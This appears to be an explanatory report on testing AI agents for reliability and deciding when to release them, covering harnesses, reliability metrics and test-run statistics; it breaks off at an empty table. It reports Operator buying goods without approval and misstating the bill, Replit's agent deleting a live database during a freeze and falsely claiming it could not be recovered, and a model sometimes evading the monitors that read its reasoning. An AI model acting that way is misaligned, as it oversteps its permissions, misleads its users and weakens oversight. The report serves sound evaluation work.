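# Testing AI agents for reliability before release, and deciding when to release them

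## What is being tested and what is being decided

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions and complete a task. A chatbot can answer a question about train times, while an agent can open the railway's website, choose a train and pay for the ticket. People use agents to write and run software, order groceries, answer customers and update company records. An agent's mistakes have effects outside the conversation, such as money spent wrongly or an email sent to the wrong person. Developers test an agent before release, while few people have access to it, to estimate how often it will make such mistakes and how much harm they will do. They then decide whether to release it, and to whom.

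### The product under test

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, permissions, instructions and checks. The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools, and the model writes a call to one of them, such as a shell command or a mouse click. The harness carries out the call, returns the result and prompts the model for the next step, in a loop. It also determines what happens when a call fails, how much of the earlier work stays in the model's input, and when the run ends. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states that anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the harness and the model together.

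Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four general-purpose harnesses, and two of those models in their makers' own harnesses as well. On 63 hard command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 4 benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in the OpenHands harness and 19 in PI, a leaner one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI, so a buyer comparing the two models would have picked a different one in each harness. Some differences between harnesses have mundane causes. PI sets no default time limit on shell commands, and 34 runs got stuck on a command that never finished. OpenHands ends a run after several identical failed actions. This stopped 55 runs, including 48 in which the model Kimi K3 kept repeating the same malformed edit.

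Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, include a control that most such comparisons lack, which is to run the same model in the same harness again with nothing changed. On 45 hard programming tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did repeating the run. Particular pairings of model and harness did show effects. The harness OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model, a deficit associated with responses being cut off at the output limit, and led a rival harness by 14 points with another. Li and colleagues counted one run per task, so chance may account for a good part of GPT-6 Astra's gain of seven tasks. Chance is a much less likely explanation for Claude's loss of 17 out of 63. Together, these results suggest that a harness change sometimes matters a great deal and often hardly at all, and that a developer can't tell which without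 running the tests again.

Developers also change harnesses after release. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, its programming agent, without changing the underlying models. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Users complained that the agent had become forgetful and less intelligent, but Anthropic did not reproduce the problem in its tests at first. The bug had not been caught in code review, automated tests or staff use. Weeks of testing had shown no loss from the instruction, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop.

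The model can also change while the product keeps its name. In 2025 OpenAI replaced the model inside Operator, its web-browsing agent, and kept the same layers of safeguards. It gave the new model extra training on when to ask the user for confirmation.

An agent's permissions and users are also part of the product. In March 2025 OpenAI offered the original Operator model to selected outside developers, and an update to its *Operator System Card* (2025) listed the added risks. Developers could rewrite the model's standing instructions, which made it easier to get around its refusals. They could also run it outside a browser, where a successful prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page, email or file and meant to redirect an agent) could reach the files on a computer. Although the model was the same, its failure rate in the browser product was a poor guide to how often it would fail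 in these new settings.

### Capability and reliability

A bookkeeper who can reconcile a difficult set of accounts has shown capability. Before leaving that bookkeeper alone with the company's bank login, an employer would also consider whether the accounts come out right every month or only in some, whether one missing receipt throws the work off, whether the bookkeeper speaks up when unsure, and whether a mistake would take an afternoon to fix or lose the payroll. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan make this point about AI agents by comparing them to coworkers.

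Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently it does a task under ordinary variation, with failures that are predictable and limited in harm. The usual benchmark score, an average success rate, mixes the two. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve separate measures of reliability and observes that an average cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but they have to check everything the second one does.

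The quality of an agent's best work and how consistently it produces that work can change separately. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three harnesses on long AI research tasks and found that a model's best result out of three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between harnesses, while its average over three attempts differed by up to 0.055. This difference is small, but it fits the idea that a harness can change how often an agent produces its best work without much changing how good that work is.

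How reliable an agent must be depends on whether a person checks its output. If a programming assistant suggests a bad variable name, the person reading the suggestion loses only a moment. An agent that works unattended must be more reliable, because no one is there to catch its mistakes.

### Two failures

OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025 as a preview for customers with a $200 subscription. It reads screenshots of a web browser and moves the cursor. In February the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Fowler describes in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) how he logged the agent in to grocery services, which gave it access to the credit cards saved there, and then walked away from the computer. Operator bought eggs for $13.19. The tip, delivery and fees brought the bill to $31.43, but Operator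 reported it as $19.68. Fowler had asked only for a search and had not approved a purchase. OpenAI answered that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. Those safeguards included a confirmation policy, a set of rules for when an agent must ask the user before acting, and it required Operator to ask before making purchases.

OpenAI had measured this kind of failure before launch. It first ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled expected use and counted 13 errors. Eight were easy to undo, and the other five, including a wrong item in a food order, were hard to reverse or possibly severe. OpenAI then added confirmations and ran 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action. On average, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Operator's failure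 to ask in the other 8% of cases was a known gap, meaning a failure that the developer has measured or acknowledged and that remains at release.

A test that could have predicted the egg purchase would need to be more specific than that average. It would give the agent a request to search, a shop account with a saved card, and a user who has left the screen. It would repeat the task many times, because a lapse that occurs in one run out of twelve often won't appear in the first five. It would report purchases separately from the other categories, and it would check for the order in the shop's records, since Operator's summary got even the price wrong. Anthropic makes the same distinction for a flight-booking agent, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent reports at the end.

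The second case did more damage. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. After nine days, by SaaStr's account, the agent deleted the live production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025), working from Lemkin's posts, reported that this happened during a declared "code and action freeze". SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters. The agent then said that nobody could recover the data, but SaaStr did recover it, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's own quick-start documentation described how to roll a database back. This account comes from the customer, but the repairs that Replit announced within 72 hours are consistent with it.

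Checking the agent's permissions before release could have revealed part of this failure without any statistics. The development and live versions of the app shared one database, so an agent working on a draft could delete real records. A tester could also have examined the agent's behaviour by declaring a freeze, returning unexpectedly empty query results (SaaStr reports that the destructive commands followed such results), and recording whether the agent issued any command that changes data. The tester could then have asked the agent how to restore the database and compared its answer with the documentation.

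Most of the repairs SaaStr describes were to the harness and its permissions. Replit separated the two databases, confined the agent to the development one by default, and added a one-click restore and a mode for planning without touching code. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode amounted to an enforceable freeze, but withholding a permission from the agent does block the action in every run. Operator's lapse was harder to fix, because a shopping agent has to be able to buy things, and the model has to judge from the request whether to buy now. A developer can only estimate how often the model misjudges this and try to lower that rate.

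### From training to general availability

Developers often use staged release, giving access first to a small group of employees and widening it as evidence comes in. OpenAI first gave Operator to its own staff in a version with no safeguards, and told them to step in before it did real harm. By 2026 the company treated internal use as a risk in its own right. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on what it had seen, and then restored limited access. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use served as a release gate, a condition that a model or product must meet before it moves to wider use.

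OpenAI next gave Operator to outside testers in twenty countries and asked them to break its safeguards. Because the agent had access to the live internet, the testers had to avoid tasks that could do real harm, and they sometimes built mock websites and mailboxes instead. OpenAI conceded that their findings might therefore miss the worst real-world risks. It gave this as its reason for starting with a preview, in which a limited group of customers uses the product for real tasks while the developer watches closely. OpenAI later included Operator's abilities in a broader product. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes that product as building on the controls from the preview.

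Companies also widen access in steps. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organizations, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI kept access off for business customers until an administrator turned it on.

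At each of these points the developer can release the product to the next group, restrict it, delay it or cancel it. Restriction is the broadest option, since it can limit the users, the tasks or the permissions. At launch, Operator refused banking transactions and stock trades, and on certain sites, such as email, it paused whenever the user stopped watching. The 2026 pause in internal access was a delay. Cancelling means never releasing that version.

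Developers face the release decision again each time they change an agent. After the trouble with Claude Code, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to the agent's standing instructions, and to roll out gradually any change that might make it less intelligent. Businesses that adopt an agent must also decide when to put it into live work, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that they set reliability thresholds before moving it out of a test environment.

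Much of what outsiders know about these tests comes from system cards, the documents in which developers report the tests and known risks of a model or product. All the pre-launch figures for Operator given above come from its card, which OpenAI published at launch. The developer chooses the tests, runs or commissions them, and writes up the results. The Operator card includes many unflattering numbers, but it sets no pass mark for confirmations, so a reader cannot tell whether 85% would have stopped the release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary that accompanied the later model's card, describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly less likely than its predecessor to make unauthorized transactions or lose data, but gives no rate for either. OpenAI released the new model despite a change for the worse that the overview also discloses. Under adversarial instructions, the model could sometimes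 evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning.

The purchase of Fowler's eggs raises three questions that recur throughout this report. What could testers infer from a result of 92% on 607 tasks about a purchase on a website they may never have tried, made after the customer had walked away? Why did OpenAI release Operator when its own figures showed that the agent would sometimes act without asking? How much did competition affect the release date, given that Google and Anthropic were promoting their own agents that winter?

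## Measuring reliability separately from average success

Two agents that each succeed in 80% of their test runs can fail in different ways. Agent A always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the other 20%. Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at any task. A benchmark that runs each task once and averages the results gives both agents about the same score.

Running each task several times shows the difference between agents A and B. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k separate attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. The metric comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer service. Agent A's pass^8 is 0.80, because it always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Agent B has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task, so its pass^8 is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 0.17. If eight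 customers make the same refund request, agent B has about a one in six chance of handling all eight correctly.

Developers often report a similar-looking measure, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It ranks the two agents in the opposite order. With eight attempts, agent A still scores 0.80, while agent B scores above 0.99999. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate eight versions of a function and keep the one that works. It is the wrong measure for an agent that issues refunds, because every attempt takes effect.

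Rabanser and colleagues summarize repeated runs with a measure they call outcome consistency. For each task, they compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then average over all tasks. The score is 1 if each task's runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half of each task's runs succeed. Agent A scores 1, and Agent B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

An earlier version of this formula overestimated the variation between runs, according to the team's online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Any task with both successes and failures scored below zero, and the software reset the score to zero. The range of 30% to 75% in the team's first announcement comes from the old formula and understates consistency. The corrected formula slightly overstates consistency when there are few runs. With five runs per task, agent B would score 0.49 on average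 instead of 0.36, because all five runs would happen to succeed on about a third of the tasks.

Outcome consistency has to be read alongside the success rate, since an agent that fails at everything also scores 1. Pass^k avoids this problem, but it combines capability and consistency, so a low value doesn't show which of the two is lacking.

### Twelve measures in four groups

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Using that definition requires knowing what counts as a failure and what demands the system will face. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet specify either for AI agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, and it encounters web pages and instructions that its designers did not anticipate. The researchers instead identified concerns that recur in aviation,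 nuclear power, car-making and other safety-critical industries, and turned them into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

**Consistency.** Four measures compare repeated runs of the same task under identical conditions. One is outcome consistency, and two others compare the agent's actions in each pair of runs. The first of these two compares the mix of actions, such as how often the agent searched, read a file or ran code, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between distributions. The second compares the order of actions by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other and dividing by the length of the longer sequence. Each score is 1 minus the average distance. These two scores matter to an auditor who has to check how the agent works, even when the results are right.

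The last measure in this group, resource consistency, shows how much an agent's cost, time and number of calls vary between runs. For each resource, the tester divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean, then averages these ratios and raises e to the negative of that average. An agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the chunks of text that model developers charge for) on one run and 50,000 on the next is hard to budget for.

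**Robustness.** Each of the three measures divides accuracy under altered conditions by accuracy under normal conditions, and is capped at 1. The test of sensitivity to wording uses GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to rewrite each request five times as a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations, typos and fragments but the same meaning. The test of sensitivity to the environment uses software to change the format of the data but not its content. For example, a departure time of 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM, and "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber".

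The third robustness test injects faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of the agent's tool calls. In the published pseudocode, the testing software itself retries each interrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of calls return an error to the agent. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that an agent can cope with a badly failing service.

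**Predictability.** After each task, the tester gives the agent the full record of its run and asks how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that the work is correct. Calibration measures how closely the agent's confidence matches its success rate. The tester groups tasks into bins by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin. The tester then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of tasks, and subtracts the result from 1. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The tester pairs every success with every failure and calculates the share of pairs in which the success got the higher confidence. Guessing would score 0.5.

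An agent can have good calibration and poor discrimination, or the reverse. If it reports 80% confidence on every task and is right 80% of the time, its calibration is perfect, but a user can't tell which results to check. An agent with good discrimination can be useful even if its percentages are all too high, because the user can review the half of its results with the lowest confidence. The Brier score combines the two properties. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

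Rabanser and colleagues use **safety** narrowly, to mean limits on the harm an agent does while carrying out legitimate tasks. GPT-4o checks the record of each run against a list of rules. In the customer-service tests, the rules forbid charging the wrong amount, skipping an identity check, cancelling something the customer didn't ask to cancel, and making exceptions under emotional pressure. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. The harm severity score covers only tasks with a violation. Each of these tasks gets a weight based on its worst violation (0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium, 1 for high), and the score is 1 minus the average weight.

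Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score as the plain average of three scores, one each for consistency, robustness and predictability. The consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources, with the two action measures averaged first so that actions don't count double. The robustness score is the average of its three ratios, and the predictability score is the Brier score alone.

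Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score and treat it as a constraint that an agent must meet whatever its other scores are. They calculate it as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. Including safety in the overall score could raise the total even for an agent that sometimes causes serious harm. An agent that wipes a customer's database in one task out of a hundred, and otherwise follows every rule, has a safety score of 0.99. If its other three scores averaged 0.85, including safety would raise the total to 0.885.

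### Results for fifteen models

The experiment covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model ran on two benchmarks, with one harness per benchmark. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, file reading and calculation. The team also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, excluding 24 in which other researchers had found errors. The protocol called for five runs of each task under identical conditions, plus the runs with faults or with altered wording or formats. The team turned off the random sampling of words on models that allowed it. Results still varied between runs, because small rounding differences on the servers can change a model's output.

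Averaged over both benchmarks, success rates on Princeton's dashboard range from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Newer models were slightly more reliable on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both released in April 2026, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. The dashboard has no results for models released after May 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

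The table shows four models on the τ-bench airline tasks. The figures come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and, for Gemini, from Princeton's *Provider* page on Google.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
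| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 | 0.86 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.872 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 | 0.52 |
| Compliance | 0.359 | 0.949 | 0.936 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The test has only 26 tasks, so the scores indicate roughly how many each model solved every time, sometimes or never. The success rates fit three runs per task, not the five in the protocol, since GPT-5.5's 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5 probably had mixed results on five tasks, solved 18 or 19 every time, and never solved the other two or three. GPT-5.2 probably had mixed results on six, solved 12 or 13 every time, and never solved the other seven or eight.

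An airline would care about that change, since five to seven more tasks had become dependable. Outcome consistency rose by only 0.034, the equivalent of one task, because a task that always fails also counts as consistent. For the same reason, Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.761 even though there were at most three tasks it solved in every run. The finding that consistency has barely improved is correct, but it doesn't rule out that users can rely on these agents for more than before. Pass^k would have shown the improvement, because the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from about half to about 70% on the same reconstruction.

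Performance was less steady on GAIA, where an agent can approach a question in many ways. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it an overall reliability of 0.79 there, against 0.89 on τ-bench. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the model scored 0.60 for outcome consistency, 0.71 for using a similar mix of actions from run to run, and 0.53 for taking them in a similar order. Its resource consistency was 0.61, which corresponds to a typical spread in cost and time of about half the average. Rabanser and colleagues found that costs were even less predictable on the harder questions, where Gemini and many Claude models took far more actions. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a task and doesn't always pick the same one.

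Rewording a request hurt performance more than technical faults did. On GAIA, scores for rewording ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, while 14 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 with injected faults, partly because the fault test was mild. Rewording also hurt more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because a customer-service agent that slightly misreads a request still has only a few possible actions, whereas an agent searching the whole web may start in the wrong direction and build on its mistake.

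Agents have become better at estimating how often they succeed (calibration), but not reliably better at recognizing when they have failed (discrimination). Between Google's small models Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. Gemini 3.5 Flash has the highest average success rate on the dashboard, yet its confidence is little better than chance at identifying its mistakes on GAIA, and almost exactly at chance on τ-bench, at 0.52. If a company had staff review only the agent's least confident cases, they would catch few more errors than if they chose cases at random. GPT-5.5 had better discrimination, at 0.76 on GAIA and 0.72 on τ-bench.

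Safety improved most clearly. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in about 64% of its τ-bench runs, compared with 3% to 6% for the three newer models in the table. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The judge must have rated at least one of GPT-5.5's violations as high severity, because the model's harm severity score of 0.4 means an average weight of 0.6, and a medium violation weighs only 0.5. The model's combined safety score was still 0.96.

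### Weak points of the framework

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale. Claude 3 Haiku fails 83% of tasks on average but still scores 0.69 for reliability, which left later models little room to improve. From Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the failure rate fell by about three quarters and the gap to perfect reliability fell by about half, so reliability did improve, though more slowly than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues note that if the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

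The overall score also depends more on accuracy than intended. Suppose an agent always reports its average success rate, p, as its confidence. Its Brier score is then 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%, although the agent is no better at spotting its own mistakes. Since the Brier score makes up a third of overall reliability, accuracy alone somewhat raises a model's reliability score. This strengthens the finding that reliability has improved little, because part of that small improvement may only reflect higher accuracy.

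A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research, asked whether some of the twelve measures overlap. If consistent models also tend to be well calibrated, the overall score counts one strength twice. The reviewer also objected to equal weights, since a bank should worry far more about severe violations than about varying costs, while someone using an AI research assistant might not. Rabanser and colleagues agree that users may choose other weights but give no procedure for choosing them. A buyer is better off looking at the individual scores.

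Consistency is not always desirable. Someone who asks for ideas for a novel doesn't want the same ten each time, and a programming agent that tries several approaches may get past an obstacle that would stop a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out the measures that compare the order and mix of an agent's actions across runs in such cases. Outcome consistency matters more when the agent handles money or records, because two customers with the same claim should get the same answer.

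The safety scores depend on GPT-4o as judge, and they don't show how often it is wrong. GPT-4o also rates the severity of errors from 0 to 10. Its instructions describe 6 to 8 as high severity, with exposure of personal data as an example, but the scoring counts that range as medium, which gives leaked personal data half the weight of a deleted database. Another team could reasonably have weighted the two equally. Changing these weights would alter the harm scores but not the compliance scores, so compliance is the safer figure to compare.

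The confidence scores also have a practical limit, because the tester asks for them after the agent has finished. A low score can still prompt someone to check a report or a piece of code before using it, but it can't prevent a purchase the agent has already made. Rabanser and colleagues chose this method because ordinary customers have no access to a model's internal probabilities, and it reflects what most businesses can do today. The experiment didn't test whether an agent can recognize its uncertainty before an irreversible step, which it would need to do when acting on its own.

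Two benchmarks provide limited evidence about reliability, especially since τ-bench has only 26 tasks. A single task with a mixed result moves its outcome consistency by about 0.03, so small differences between models on τ-bench mean little. Each benchmark was also run with only one harness, and a different one might change the scores. GPT-5.5's reliability differs by 0.10 between GAIA and τ-bench, so neither figure is a safe estimate of its reliability on a third kind of work.

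Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have exposed the weaknesses behind the Operator and Replit failures before release. This is plausible for Replit, because repeating the task with different wordings of the order not to delete the database might have shown that the agent sometimes ignored it. Operator is a weaker example, because OpenAI knew before launch that it sometimes failed to ask for confirmation.

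A more basic objection is that agents will become reliable anyway as they improve. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully report 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in principle, but estimate that unsupervised, high-stakes work would need success rates between 99.9% and 99.999% before the pattern of failures stopped mattering. A company that gives an agent 1,000 tasks a week would see ten failures at a 99% success rate and one at 99.9%. Whether ten is acceptable depends on whether staff can find them in time and how much damage each one does, neither of which the success rate measures.

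### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The required success rate also affects how capable an agent appears. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. To estimate the horizon, testers run the agent on tasks of many lengths, fit a curve that shows how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and find where the curve crosses 50%.

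A moderate number of tasks is enough to estimate the 50% horizon, because tasks near it produce many successes and many failures. An estimate of the 99% horizon would depend on a handful of failures, and one task with a wrong answer key could change it substantially. The 50% horizon therefore works well for comparing models over time. It is a poor guide to which tasks someone can delegate without checking the results, since few people would give a job to an agent that fails at it half the time.

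The horizon at 80% is necessarily shorter, by an amount that depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In the simplest model, an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of work. If its horizon is ten hours at 50%, it is about 3 hours and 13 minutes at 80%, and less than nine minutes at 99%. Real agents' horizons can be closer together than this if success drops sharply at a certain length, or further apart if it declines more gradually.

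A time horizon, like any other average, also doesn't show how consistently an agent performs on each task. An agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks may complete the same half every time, as agent A would, or it may have an even chance of completing each one. Only repeated runs of the same tasks can distinguish these two cases.

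## How many test runs a reliability claim needs

An agent that completes 300 test tasks without a failure has a measured failure rate of zero, but its true rate is probably higher. An agent that fails once in 200 tasks on average would still complete 300 without a failure about 22% of the time. A test with no failures can put an upper limit on an agent's failure rate, but it can't show that the rate is zero.

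If every run has the same probability p of failing, and the runs are independent, the chance that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)^n. Testers commonly use the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, the bound is about 1%.

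The same formula gives the number of runs a claim needs. At 95% confidence, showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 runs without a failure, and showing one below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. Raising the confidence to 99% takes about half as many again. The 95% means that an agent whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being under the limit, because that chance also depends on how likely the agent was to be under the limit before the test.

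OpenAI's confirmation tests for Operator averaged about 30 tasks per category of risky action. If the purchases category had 30 tasks, passing all of them would still not have ruled out a failure rate of 9.5%.

### When a failure turns up

Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 runs with no failures, 4,742 with one failure, or about 6,300 with two. The tester has to decide how many failures to allow before the test starts. If a tester plans 2,995 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,742, a bad agent has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

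Fixing the agent and restarting the test is riskier. If each new version still fails once in 1,000 tasks, each has a 5% chance of passing the test without a failure. By the fourteenth version, there is a better than even chance that at least one has passed by luck.

A strict test also rejects some good agents. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks, a tenth of the target failure rate, would fail the 2,995-run test about a quarter of the time. It would pass the longer test, which allows one failure, 92% of the time. A developer who can do the extra runs therefore has a reason to choose the longer test from the start.

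### Why 3,000 runs may count for much less

The rule of three assumes independent runs, and runs of the same task usually aren't independent. Suppose an airline's agent mishandles every booking that has two passengers with the same name, and that such bookings make up 2% of real requests. A test of 3,000 different requests drawn at random would include about 60 of them. A developer who draws 100 requests and runs each one 30 times also gets 3,000 runs, but has a 13% chance of drawing no bookings with duplicate names. The agent would then pass every run, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.1% on a failure rate that is actually 2%.

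Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same task. Agent A, which always passes or always fails a given task, has a ρ of 1. Agent B, which has the same chance of passing on every attempt at any task, has a ρ of 0. If ρ is 0.2, then 3,000 runs on 100 tasks count as about 440 independent runs, and the bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.7%. A tester can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because the outcomes don't vary. A cautious tester would count only the 100 tasks, which gives a bound of 3%. Repeats do count in full when the agent will repeat the same job after release, such as the same payroll every Friday, but the result then applies only to that job.

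The test tasks must also match the operational profile, the mix of tasks and conditions that a system meets in real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody then knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. Suppose that 1% of an agent's test tasks involve a saved payment card, but 20% of its real tasks do. Only 30 of 3,000 clean runs would involve a card, so the failure rate on card tasks could still be as high as 9.5%, which would mean failures on 1.9% of all real tasks. In a nuclear study published by the NRC, the US regulator, researchers took their test conditions from a reactor's risk assessment, which describes the situations in which the safety system would have to act. AI developers can instead draw on past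 use through deployment simulation (replaying real conversations or tasks with an unreleased model).

Graders make mistakes too. If a grader catches only 80% of failures and misses the rest at random, the tester needs 3,744 clean runs instead of 2,995. If the grader never recognizes a certain kind of failure, more runs won't help. False alarms matter more as the target gets stricter. A grader that wrongly flags one good run in 1,000 will produce about three false failures in a test of 3,000 runs, and a person has to examine each one. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, after computing had become much cheaper. They found that engineers could now simulate very extensive tests, and that the trustworthiness of the test software and its grading had become a more important source of doubt.

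Finally, the evidence applies to the version that the developer tested. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) advises developers to record every change to a model, prompt, tool or policy and retest whatever it affects, because the earlier results may no longer hold. Similarly, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, says that aircraft makers should at least assess how any modification affects the existing safety analysis. A short statement that the old analysis still applies is sometimes enough, but this is harder to justify for a retrained language model than for a new cabin light, because retraining meant to change one behaviour can affect others.

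### Errors over many steps

Long tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99 and any error ruins the task, the agent completes a 69-step task with probability 0.99^69, or about 50%. To complete 99% of such tasks, it would have to average no more than one error in about 6,900 steps.

This arithmetic assumes that every error makes the task fail, but agents can repair many of their errors. A programming agent that writes a faulty function may run it, read the error message and correct the code. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, its success rate over 69 steps is about 93%. The number of irreversible steps can matter more than the length of the task. At the same 1% error rate, an agent that repairs every error except those in three irreversible steps, such as sending a payment, would succeed 97% of the time.

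The calculation also assumes that errors are spread evenly. An agent that misreads a request at the start may get every later step wrong. If this happens in 1% of its runs and it otherwise makes no mistakes, its average error rate per step is still 1%, but it completes 99% of its 69-step tasks.

Correlated errors do harm when one system is supposed to catch another's mistakes. If an agent errs in 1% of cases and a second agent independently misses 1% of those errors, only 1 in 10,000 cases goes wrong. But if both misread the same ambiguous instruction, the second agent won't catch the first one's error. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates gave the wrong answer.

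*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

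For these reasons, multiplying the success rates of single steps is a poor substitute for running whole tasks. The calculation does show why a small improvement per step can let an agent finish much longer tasks, as long as its errors are independent and it cannot correct them.

### Targets that no test can reach

Some industries set limits far below 1 in 10,000. The FAA bases the permitted rate of a failure on the severity of its effects. A major failure significantly reduces safety margins and may injure people. A hazardous one may kill a small number of people, and a catastrophic one kills several and usually destroys the aircraft. In industrial control, IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table gives the limits for systems that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, and the failure-free record each limit would require.

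| Target | Upper limit on failures | Clean record needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
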